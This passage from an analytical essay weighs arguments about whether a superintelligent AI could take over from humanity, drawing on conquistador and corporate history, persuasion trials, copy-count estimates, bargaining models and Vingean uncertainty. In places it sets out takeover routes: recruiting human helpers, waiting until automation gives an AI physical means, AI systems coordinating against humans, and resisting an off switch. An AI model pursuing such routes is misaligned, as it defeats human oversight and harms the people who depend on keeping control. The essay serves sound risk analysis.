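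The main objection is that disease helped the Spaniards win. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* treats the epidemic as at least as important to Cortés's victory as his military resources and strategy. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro and killed the previous emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war. One reply is that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if nine people in ten had died. But an epidemic on that scale also kills commanders, leaves fields untended and breaks up the organisation that makes a large army effective.

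The objection is weaker for Mexico, because smallpox reached the capital only after Cortés had taken the emperor Moctezuma captive and formed his most important alliance. In the same period, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured a series of Indian Ocean ports, usually with about a thousand men and no help from disease. However, he took ports rather than empires, and he had better warships than his opponents.

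Local allies explain much of the rest. Most of the soldiers on both sides in Mexico were native people, and many of those fighting with Cortés wanted to overthrow Aztec rule. He used a small force to assemble a large one and ended up in charge of it, so in terms of the contest model, he had more than 600 men's worth of resources. That makes the victory less astonishing but no less worrying as a precedent, since an AI could also look for human allies, who might fare as badly as Cortés's allies eventually did.

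Historians also disagree about how large the technological gap was. One military historian puts the armies of the Americas thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. He thinks that horses, steel and disciplined formations would each probably have been decisive, and that guns mattered less. On that view, the conquerors won through overwhelming technology, and an AI would have to develop or obtain something comparable before it could do the same.

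A small force with these advantages could still fail. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Defenders who know what is coming can also do better. In the 1850s Japan's government learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming. Japan was far behind in weapons, but it kept its independence and modernised. People have spent years discussing how an AI might try to take over, so in this respect their position is closer to Japan's than to Atahualpa's.

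The conquests are the weakest evidence about intelligence itself, because there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. They won with technology, experience, disease and alliances. Their victories are good evidence that a side with few resources can sometimes defeat one with many, but they support the scaling premise only if greater intelligence would give an AI substitutes for the Spaniards' advantages.

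### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace also tests the argument for catastrophe by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that don't exactly match human values, can do things far beyond any individual, and seek money and influence. If superhuman ability and imperfect goals were enough for a takeover, corporations should already have taken over. They cause problems, but few people expect them to end human control of the future. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much unless it includes a relevant difference between corporations and AI.

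She anticipates three possible differences: corporations can be restrained by the people in them, are not intelligent enough, and don't pursue their goals coherently enough. The first is the most convincing. A company that wanted to overthrow a government would need the cooperation of employees who could refuse, resign or go to the police. If AI systems with shared goals did the work, that restraint would disappear. It would also weaken in an ordinary company that replaced most of its staff with AI.

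Lack of intelligence is a less complete explanation in the case of large companies. They can divide up work and consult experts, which makes them superhuman at tasks such as designing aircraft. But nobody in a company thinks better than the best humans, and meetings combine people's knowledge slowly. A company is therefore much weaker than a superintelligence at problems that one mind has to grasp as a whole. Companies may also be less coherent than an AI would be, because managers and departments pursue their own interests. A large group of AI systems could have the same problem if their goals differed.

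Grace's list leaves out competition. Each corporation faces rivals and governments of similar or greater ability. For the same reason, a powerful country such as China can't take over the world, although it is far more capable than any individual. An AI would be in a similar position if it were surrounded by other capable AI systems that people could trust, but not if it were far ahead of everyone else.

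At least one corporation has taken over a large territory. In 1757 the East India Company, which had its own army, defeated the much larger forces of the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after making a secret deal with one of his commanders. Over the following century it came to rule much of India. It was made of people and far from superintelligent, but no local power could stop it. The British government was able to take over its territories in 1858 because the Company had always depended on the more powerful British state.

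## What a takeover needs besides intelligence

The East India Company's managers had an army, a royal charter and local allies. An AI that wanted to rule would probably start with none of these, so its chances depend on how far greater intelligence could replace them or help it get them.

Bales asks what must be true for humans to lose power when AI systems gain it. He separates *power to* do things from *power over* people. The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. But one party can gain that kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more too. Someone always loses, however, when another party gains illegitimate power over people. So anyone who argues directly from "AI will become powerful" to "humans will lose power" is using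 "power" in two different senses.

Bales sees two main ways to fill the gap. AI systems might control people in order to use their labour or stop them interfering, or they might take so many resources that people had too few left. The motive to control people is strongest in a middle range of ability. A weak system couldn't do it, and an extremely strong one would have little use for human labour and little to fear from resistance. Whether an AI has reason to take over also depends on how much it wants. A system that only has to advise on a stock trade within the next minute gains nothing by running a country, but one that wants as much money as possible, for ever, might.

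Accepting premise 2 means granting the ambition, but several claims on Bales's list remain open, and none of them follows from high intelligence: that AI systems will outnumber people, that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power, that force will serve them better than peaceful cooperation, and that their gains will come at people's expense.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a system's effective power as a function of its cognitive abilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination with others, given the institutions and controls around it. A model with modest abilities and an important job may therefore matter more than a brilliant one that only answers questions. But they leave the function unspecified, and the scaling premise depends on its form. In the contest model described earlier, a large enough quality advantage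 makes up for any shortage of resources. But if some input is essential, intelligence can't replace it, though it may still help an AI to get it.

### Knowledge from experiments

Inventing new technology takes raw materials, precise machinery, test results and skills that people learn only by doing the work, as well as intelligence. This weakens the common suggestion that a superintelligence could use new technology to make up for a shortage of everything else. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out.

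The program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It could do that because a computer can work out from the rules of Go who has won. Go is therefore a misleading comparison for problems such as predicting whether a new material will crack, which a computer can't work out the same way because nobody knows the rules yet.

titotal, a computational physicist, doubts that simulation could replace such tests. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and molecules, but solving them exactly quickly becomes impossible. In the most direct method, describing *n* electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 10^(3n) numbers. A water molecule has ten electrons, so it would take 10^30. Scientists use approximations instead, and learn how far to trust them by comparing them with experiments. A superintelligence would probably find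 better approximations, but it would have to check those too.

Someone who expects a takeover can answer that a better reasoner needs fewer experiments. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. In a separate essay, titotal disputed this. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. A webcam can't detect a difference that small, so a superintelligence might think of Einstein's theory but couldn't tell from the video whether it was true.

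Good evidence supports a more modest version of the answer. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, each of which could take researchers months or years to determine in a laboratory. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 shapes that researchers had already determined. So existing data can contain far more than people have learned from it, and a superintelligence would have nearly all published science to work from.

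The time an AI saves on a project depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is building and testing. Suppose a project takes people four years of thinking and six years of building and testing. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes the thinking in about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years. If the AI also needs only a tenth as much building and testing, the project takes less than eight months. Once thinking takes up little of the total time, needing fewer experiments matters much more than thinking faster, and nobody knows how many fewer a superintelligence would need.

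Software is the main exception, because many of its tests run in seconds and need no materials. An AI could get far ahead in computer security or some parts of AI research while remaining slow at building aircraft. It might also be able to take over with existing technology, and then the need for experiments would offer little protection.

### Energy, chips and factories

To keep running, an AI also needs electricity, replacement chips and someone to repair what breaks, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars. Intelligence can't substitute for any of this. As long as people run the power stations and factories, an AI that killed them would soon stop running, so it would have to gain control while keeping them at work.

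People could in principle use this dependence to stop a takeover, but they would have to notice the danger, find the systems responsible, agree to act and live with the consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a nominal right to withdraw a system is of little use to people who have lost the knowledge and resources to manage without it. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on AI, shutting it down could itself be disastrous.

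Automation lets AI operate with less human help and makes people rely on it more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future AI that has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own. Companies have commercial reasons to build automated factories and put AI in charge of them. An AI might therefore get the physical means it needed by being useful and waiting, which would take patience more than exceptional intelligence. Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because people might discover its goals or replace it with a safer system.

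### Authority and persuasion

AI systems generally can't own property, make contracts or hold office in their own name, so they need people or companies to do these things for them. These helpers can change their minds, and governments can freeze their assets. An AI that communicates by text or video might also struggle to inspire the kind of loyalty that conquerors such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan won partly through their presence and their victories.

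However, influence doesn't require formal authority. A system may have technical access that nobody meant to give it, or it may sway the person who has the authority. How far an AI could get without legal standing therefore depends partly on how well it persuades people, which researchers have measured in several large trials.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people of increasing skill in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The most skilled human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.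 Participants moved towards the persuader's side by the following amounts, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic:

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of online workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

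The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

Another experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

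The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, though an AI seeking power would have no reason to write that slowly. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This suggests that the AI's influence comes from speed and wide knowledge rather than a superhuman form of rhetoric.

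*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Participants in these trials were poor at telling them apart. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also reports two survey experiments, with 19,145 people, in which AI models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. People may also resist an AI's arguments less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued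 back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

But the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Hidden persuasion also appears much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive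 conversation moved it by 0.36. An AI seeking mass support would apparently have to campaign openly, where people could respond.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI has had such persuasive effects outside studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. One likely reason is that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and few would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger unless someone paid them.

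None of these trials asked anyone to do anything dangerous or illegal. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question is very different from getting an official to hand over control. Average effects also matter less if an AI needs a few helpers rather than a majority. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help. An AI that approached 100,000 people would find about ten helpers, but it would give the other 99,990 a chance to report it. Helpers who didn't know what they were contributing to would be easier to find and less likely to report it.

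### Numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that stopped training could use the same computing power to run a great many copies:

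total working time of the copies = computation used in training / computation needed per second of work

Karnofsky assumes that training an AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. With the computing power used for training, the developer could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could also research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

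The answer is only as reliable as its two assumptions, which Karnofsky adapted from a report estimating the cost of human-level AI. If training took a thousandth of the computation and running each copy took the same amount as before, the developer could run only 300,000 copies for a year. Ultimately, the total computing power in existence and who controls it matter, not how much one developer used in training.

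Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Together they would do the work of tens of millions of people or more. At 50 times human speed, a copy would do about seven weeks of human thinking in a day, though it might still have to wait for physical processes.

This argument doesn't need premise 3, the scaling premise. If the AI side can win through numbers, it doesn't matter how much a mind's chance of success rises with its intelligence. Karnofsky compares the situation to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them.

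The argument requires the copies to cooperate and to keep their access to computers that people own. Large workforces seldom take over the companies that employ them, partly because the workers want different things and managers can dismiss them. Copies of one model might want the same thing, which would remove the first obstacle. But systems that share a model can also make correlated errors, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, so a trap that caught one copy might catch them all.

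### Defenders with AI, and rivalry among AI systems

Humans could run copies of AI systems too. Bales points out that people under attack from an AI would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that these might reduce the attacker's advantage even if they were less sophisticated. If several AI systems were competing for power, people might also ally with some of them against others.

Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology. He doubts that it would help if AI systems had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against humans. In that case, the total strength of AI would matter more than how many companies and governments had it, and the systems people were counting on for help might join the AIs working against them.

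So the disagreement is about whether AI systems would side with one another. Two systems can have different goals that are both bad for humans. If each wants all the world's resources for a different purpose, each has reason to fear the other. Bales says cooperation among them would depend partly on whether humans had anything to offer an AI ally and whether AI systems could make agreements with one another more reliably than with people.

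Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob could overpower him, but nobody wants to be among the first six. Goldstein therefore suggests keeping many different designs of AI in use, since systems that think in very different ways may find it harder to act together. The example also applies to humans, because companies and governments would have to act together to shut down a dangerous AI, and those that acted first might lose the most.

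Goldstein thinks AI systems would not need a government to fight a war. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised groups can disrupt a state. He thinks states with weak institutions would be most vulnerable, and that a successful revolt in one could give AI systems a state of their own.

### Bargaining instead of war

Two sides with opposed goals usually have good reason not to fight. Goldstein applies a model that Fearon published in 1995, in which sides A and B divide resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A has a probability *p* of winning everything, but the war destroys a share *d*. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer a settlement that gives A a share *x* whenever

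p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The distance between these limits always equals *d*, because a settlement saves the resources that war would destroy, and the two sides can divide them. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, both do better with any settlement that gives A between 40% and 60%.

But a peaceful settlement could still leave humans with very little. If an AI had a 90% chance of winning the same war, it would demand at least 72%, and humans would do better to accept any share above 8% than to fight. A settlement that left them with 10% could be a takeover without any fighting. Bales describes a different outcome, where humans keep most of Earth because their weapons are destructive enough to deter an attack, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. People could live well in that future but have no say in most of what happened.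 The bargaining model is therefore a better reason to doubt that there would be a war than to doubt that AI would end up in control.

Goldstein argues that AI and humans are more likely to fight than the basic model suggests, because they might disagree about who would win. No settlement satisfies both sides if the AI rates its chances of winning more than d / (1 − d) higher than humans do, where d is the share of what is at stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A gap that large is plausible because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has ever fought such a war, and each side has reason to bluff. Some people may also assume that an AI could never win.

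A changing balance of power can also prevent a settlement. An AI that became more capable every year could demand better terms later, whatever it had promised. Humans who expected this might attack while they still had a good chance, and an AI that expected their attack might attack first. Some of the most obvious terms would also change the balance. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken the humans.

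A war between humans and AI systems might be hard to limit. Armies sometimes spare civilians and cities because they have their own to protect, but AI systems might have neither. Goldstein gives the example of a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have customs and precedents that help them predict whether an enemy will hold back, but humans and AI systems would have none with each other.

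Goldstein's proposals for keeping the peace include slowing the growth of AI abilities and giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Trade would then make peace more valuable to both sides. Bales also thinks an AI might gain more from trade than from force, but he notes that economic pressure can be a form of control. Legal rights would also remove a barrier to a takeover, because an AI that could own property would no longer need a person to hold it on its behalf.

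This argument applies to AI whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Goldstein excludes much stronger systems because they would have as little reason to negotiate with humans as people have to negotiate with ants. In the model, as the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty and what it would lose by fighting approaches zero, the most it would offer humans also approaches zero. A superintelligence would not be in that position at first, because it would still need people to supply its electricity and make its chips.

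## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

An AI might gain power by copying itself, persuading people or striking bargains, but nobody can say which of these methods it would use, in what order, or how humans would respond. Many people who expect a takeover think this doesn't matter, because someone who plays chess worse than Stockfish can't predict its moves but can still predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to the real world in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will get what it wants.

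*What is Vingean uncertainty?* uses the example of a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Even if you chose an opening and prepared an answer to each of his likely replies, you would almost certainly lose.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky worked out this argument in blog posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he asks what he expects to observe if Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would name the best move he could see, which would be the same for both.

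Believing that Kasparov is better means giving more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. Yudkowsky can't say which of the vast number of such positions will appear, but a draw or a loss would count against his belief.

In his other example, a local friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. For that he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the streets, but not where in the city they started.

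One reader replied that this is not strange, because a thermostat is predictable in the same way. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for weeks without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating responds to whatever disturbs the temperature, so its actions vary while the result stays the same. The reader added that we understand exactly how a thermostat holds the temperature but know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins. We expect him to win because of his record against other masters.

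### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky later named this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, wrote back: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that once such minds existed, humans would no longer be able to understand the world.

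Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, accepts only part of this. Under Vingean uncertainty, people become less confident about an agent's exact actions but more confident about the outcome. A separate entry, *Vinge's Principle*, covers the part about actions. It says that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, could play at least as well by making those moves. A reader objected that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That's true, and anyone can predict the chess program Stockfish by running a second copy. The principle is therefore about what people can foresee without such help.

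A thought experiment shows that confidence about who will win doesn't have to depend on predictions about the moves. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue could make in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. You have the same forecast for each opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably strong for a reason you missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

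A simpler game shows why. Suppose a player has to make ten choices in a row, each between two moves, one of which loses immediately. You can't tell the good moves from the bad ones, so you give each a 50% chance of being played. An expert who can always tell them apart survives all ten choices, while someone tossing a coin does so about once in 1,024 attempts. You predict single moves equally badly for both players, but you can predict that the expert will survive because you know the expert picks the good move each time.

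Unpredictable moves are not evidence of strength, since a beginner who moves at random is also hard to predict and usually loses. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* similarly argues that an AI might surprise people by searching among strategies that humans find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

### Two ways to estimate the same probability

The probability that a player wins is a sum over all the ways of winning:

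P(win) = P(g₁) + P(g₂) + P(g₃) + …

Each *g* is one complete game that ends in a win for that player. Nobody can calculate this sum for chess. After five moves by each side, there are already about 69 trillion possible sequences.

But one can estimate the total directly from past results. If a player has won *w* of *n* similar games, a simple estimate is

P(win) ≈ (w + 1) / (n + 2)

If Stockfish has won 100 games out of 100 against players like you, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 99% chance of winning the next. The rule assumes that every possible win rate was equally likely before the first game, and it uses only the number of games and wins.

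A well-tested theory can take the place of a track record. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, each ticket has about one chance in 14 million of winning, and anyone can work this out before the first draw. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their version of this example. They say that predicting your ticket will lose is an "easy call", while predicting which numbers will come up is a "hard call". They think it is also an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and a hard call how it would do so.

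So the lack of a pathway alone doesn't justify rejecting a prediction. An outcome's total probability can be high even if nobody can name a single pathway to it. But the prediction then needs other evidence, and both the chess player's record and the lottery's arithmetic are very strong evidence. Even with strong evidence, an easy call can fail. The book gives the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived after her airliner broke up in mid-air in 1972.

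### What the inference needs

When the prediction is about a player, as in chess, it is sound only under certain conditions:

- *A track record.* The player has usually won contests of this kind against similar opponents.
- *A winnable start.* The player can still win from the position in which the contest begins.
- *Room for unforeseen moves.* There are more good strategies than the weaker side can find and block.
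- *A known aim.* We know what the player is trying to bring about.

An even game against Stockfish meets all four conditions. If any of them fails, the prediction can fail too, even though Stockfish is just as strong. Someone who knew only that Stockfish was the better player would have bet on it in titotal's games, where it started without its queen, and would have lost nine bets out of ten. The prediction can also fail because the stronger player is trying to lose, as a grandmaster might when playing a child.

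A competent person can foresee every possible move in noughts and crosses, and so can always force a draw. Another of these encyclopedia entries, *rich domain*, names the opposite case. A domain is "rich", relative to human intelligence, if it has too many strategies for people to search and its known rules don't let them easily rule out particular outcomes.

Even noughts and crosses may be richer than it looks if the players are in the real world. Arbital's example is an AI that turns some of its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists similar tactics for chess, including bribing the referee, drugging the opponent and switching pieces when nobody is looking.

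The weaker side might not recognise a winning strategy even if it saw one. People in the 11th century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have given them no reason to think the machine would work, because they didn't know the relevant physics. Like Rendall and colleagues' example of viruses, the example shows that a threat can be real even if nobody can picture it, but not that the threat is likely.

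### Ice cubes and pinballs

Some outcomes are predictable even though nobody is trying to bring them about. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will have melted, because it is melted in almost every possible arrangement of the molecules. *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* uses the law behind this, the second law of thermodynamics, to reject any design for a perpetual-motion machine, however many gears it has, without finding the faulty part.

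Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains easy calls as predictions about the equilibrium a system reaches regardless of the path it takes. Quirk finds the book's argument persuasive in many respects but objects that examples from physics suggest the certainty of a natural law. This is a good objection, because physicists know why ice melts and have tested the theory many times, but nobody has a comparable theory of who ends up in control of a planet.

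A takeover does resemble an equilibrium in one respect, because by definition humans can't reverse it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, if AI had a constant 2% chance of taking over each year, we could calculate an 87% chance of a takeover within a century without knowing in which year it would happen, or how.

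The result depends on the yearly risk staying the same. If people halved that risk every ten years, the total would never exceed about 26%. Unlike an ice cube in hot water, which can only melt, this contest may also have more than one lasting outcome. People could reach a secure arrangement as permanent as a takeover, for instance by building AI that reliably protected them from other AI.

Chance can also limit what a player can achieve. The research group AI Impacts calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk in the machine. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk, so not even a superintelligence could plan a shot with more bounces than that. A skilled player can still keep the ball in play for a long time, because the flippers give many chances to correct its course. Whether an AI could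 steer events it couldn't foresee would likewise depend on how often it got to act and whether a single mistake could end its attempt.

### Climate, weather and casinos

People who defend easy calls often mention the climate. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day in 2100, but climate scientists can estimate how warm the decade will be if they assume a level of emissions. Much of the daily variation cancels out in the average, and the average depends on how much energy the Earth absorbs and gives off, which physicists understand well. Climate scientists also forecast temperatures for 2040 and 2070, so other people can check their models before 2100. Whether anyone can check a forecast of takeover similarly is a separate dispute, which *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) raises in its title.

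A sudden takeover attempt is more like a day's weather than a climate, because it happens once and nothing averages out. The comparison with climate fits a gradual takeover better. Suppose an AI makes a long series of equal bets with a small edge, as a casino does, and wins each with a probability of 52%. Its chance of being ahead is only about 62% after 100 bets but above 99.99% after 10,000, although nobody can predict the result of any single bet.

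The forecast is this reliable only if the bets are independent and the other side keeps accepting them. Casinos ban players who count cards, and people who saw an AI getting richer every year could change the rules too. A single event, such as a law against AI-run companies, could also wipe out thousands of gains at once. Still, this argument suggests that if the AI has a lasting advantage in ordinary dealings, a prediction of a slow takeover is easier to defend without a pathway than a prediction of a fast one.

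### Wars between unequal states

When a large state attacks a small one, outsiders often name the likely winner without seeing either side's plans. They know which side has more soldiers, money and factories, and how such wars have gone before. Such a war resembles a struggle for control of the world more than any game does, because the two sides start with different resources, other states can join in, and nobody sets the rules.

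The stronger side in a war wins much less reliably than Stockfish does. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the much stronger side won about 70% of conflicts between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998, and only about half of those after 1950. Winning also meant different things to the two sides. North Vietnam could win by fighting until the Americans went home, without defeating their army. Someone who knew each side's strength but misjudged how much each was willing to suffer would have predicted the wrong winner.

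These wars are evidence about resources rather than intelligence, and the AI would at first have fewer resources than humans. But they do show how confidently we can predict the winner of such a contest without knowing how it will win. Odds of about two to one are useful to a general, but they are far from the near certainty that an ice cube will melt in a warm room.

### How a takeover compares

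Under premise 2, the AI's known aim is control. It doesn't matter much that people may not know what the AI wants control *for*. Arbital compares this to finding a huge alien machine. An engineer could guess what its metal pipes and superconducting cables did without knowing the machine's final purpose. But premise 2 doesn't specify how much the AI would risk for control, or whether it would accept a settlement. In chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss. If humans and an AI could both gain from a deal, as in Goldstein's bargaining model, it isn't clear what "winning" would mean.

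There is almost certainly room for unforeseen moves. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives geopolitics as an example of a domain whose known workings set no absolute bounds on what an agent could achieve. Arbital therefore recommends assuming at least a one-in-three chance that people can't foresee all the strategies open to a superintelligence, unless its options are extremely restricted. This is a cautious rule for engineers, who have to worry about a loophole even if it probably isn't there, and it doesn't measure how likely the AI would be to win. A domain like geopolitics also allows moves that the AI hasn't foreseen, including moves by humans and other AI systems.

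It is much less clear whether the AI would start from a winnable position. That depends on things like how many copies it could run, who controlled the power stations and whether other AI systems helped the defenders. Someone who knew only that the AI was far more intelligent than its opponents would know none of these things.

No superintelligence has ever tried to take over a world, so there is no track record. With *w* and *n* both zero, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half. That figure is only the rule's starting assumption, and a different assumption would change it. Defenders can correctly reply that the first successful takeover would also be the last, so humans could never collect a record of takeovers and shouldn't take comfort from not having one. But that reply doesn't supply the evidence a record would have given.

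One could instead estimate the odds from similar past events, but people disagree about which events are similar. Machines almost always beat people at board games, small expeditions attacking empires have sometimes won, and companies have hardly ever overthrown powerful states despite having had centuries to do so. Each comparison resembles a takeover in one way and differs in others, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which one a person chooses.

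In another kind of easy call, Yudkowsky and Soares see that something looks possible under the laws of physics and predict that somebody will eventually do it. Such predictions have come true before. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds fly and expected people to fly too, and about 400 years later they did, though not with the flapping wings he had drawn. Quirk's list of the book's easy calls includes one, dated 2006, that superintelligence would be able to predict how some carefully chosen proteins fold. AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins without being a superintelligence. But neither aviators nor biologists faced an opponent trying to stop them, so these successes support premise 1, that humans will build superintelligence, much better than they support a prediction about who would win a contest.

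### Whether "better player" assumes the conclusion

Critics say that the comparison with Stockfish assumes what it has to prove, much as the goal definition of intelligence makes the scaling premise nearly true by definition. If a "better player" is one who would win, then calling an AI the better player in a contest for control only states the conclusion. Yudkowsky's analysis of Kasparov strengthens this objection, because he treated the belief that Kasparov is better as a prediction about results. In chess, decades of games supported that prediction. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclusively settle.

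Critics also question whether humans and AI systems would be playing a single game that one side could be better at. The comparison with chess treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another, and assumes that each side wants only to defeat the other. But some humans might side with an AI and some AI systems with humans, so the outcome may not be as predictable as a game of chess.

Defenders can reply that "smarter" has a meaning of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smarter chess player as one who knows more truths about what is possible in chess. The rules determine every consequence of a move, but no human can work them all out, so a strong player's surprising move reveals a fact that the weaker player didn't know. By analogy, a superintelligence would know more about what is possible in the real world. People could learn this from its discoveries in science, engineering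 and persuasion before it tried to take over. They can also sometimes predict a winner without a record in exactly the same game. For example, a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess from a shuffled starting position, even if the grandmaster has never played it before.

This reply answers the charge of circularity but relies on the scaling premise, because designing a drug differs from defeating an army much more than shuffled chess differs from ordinary chess. The Stockfish comparison can show that someone with good grounds for the scaling premise, and for thinking the AI's position is winnable, doesn't also need a pathway, but it can't provide those grounds.

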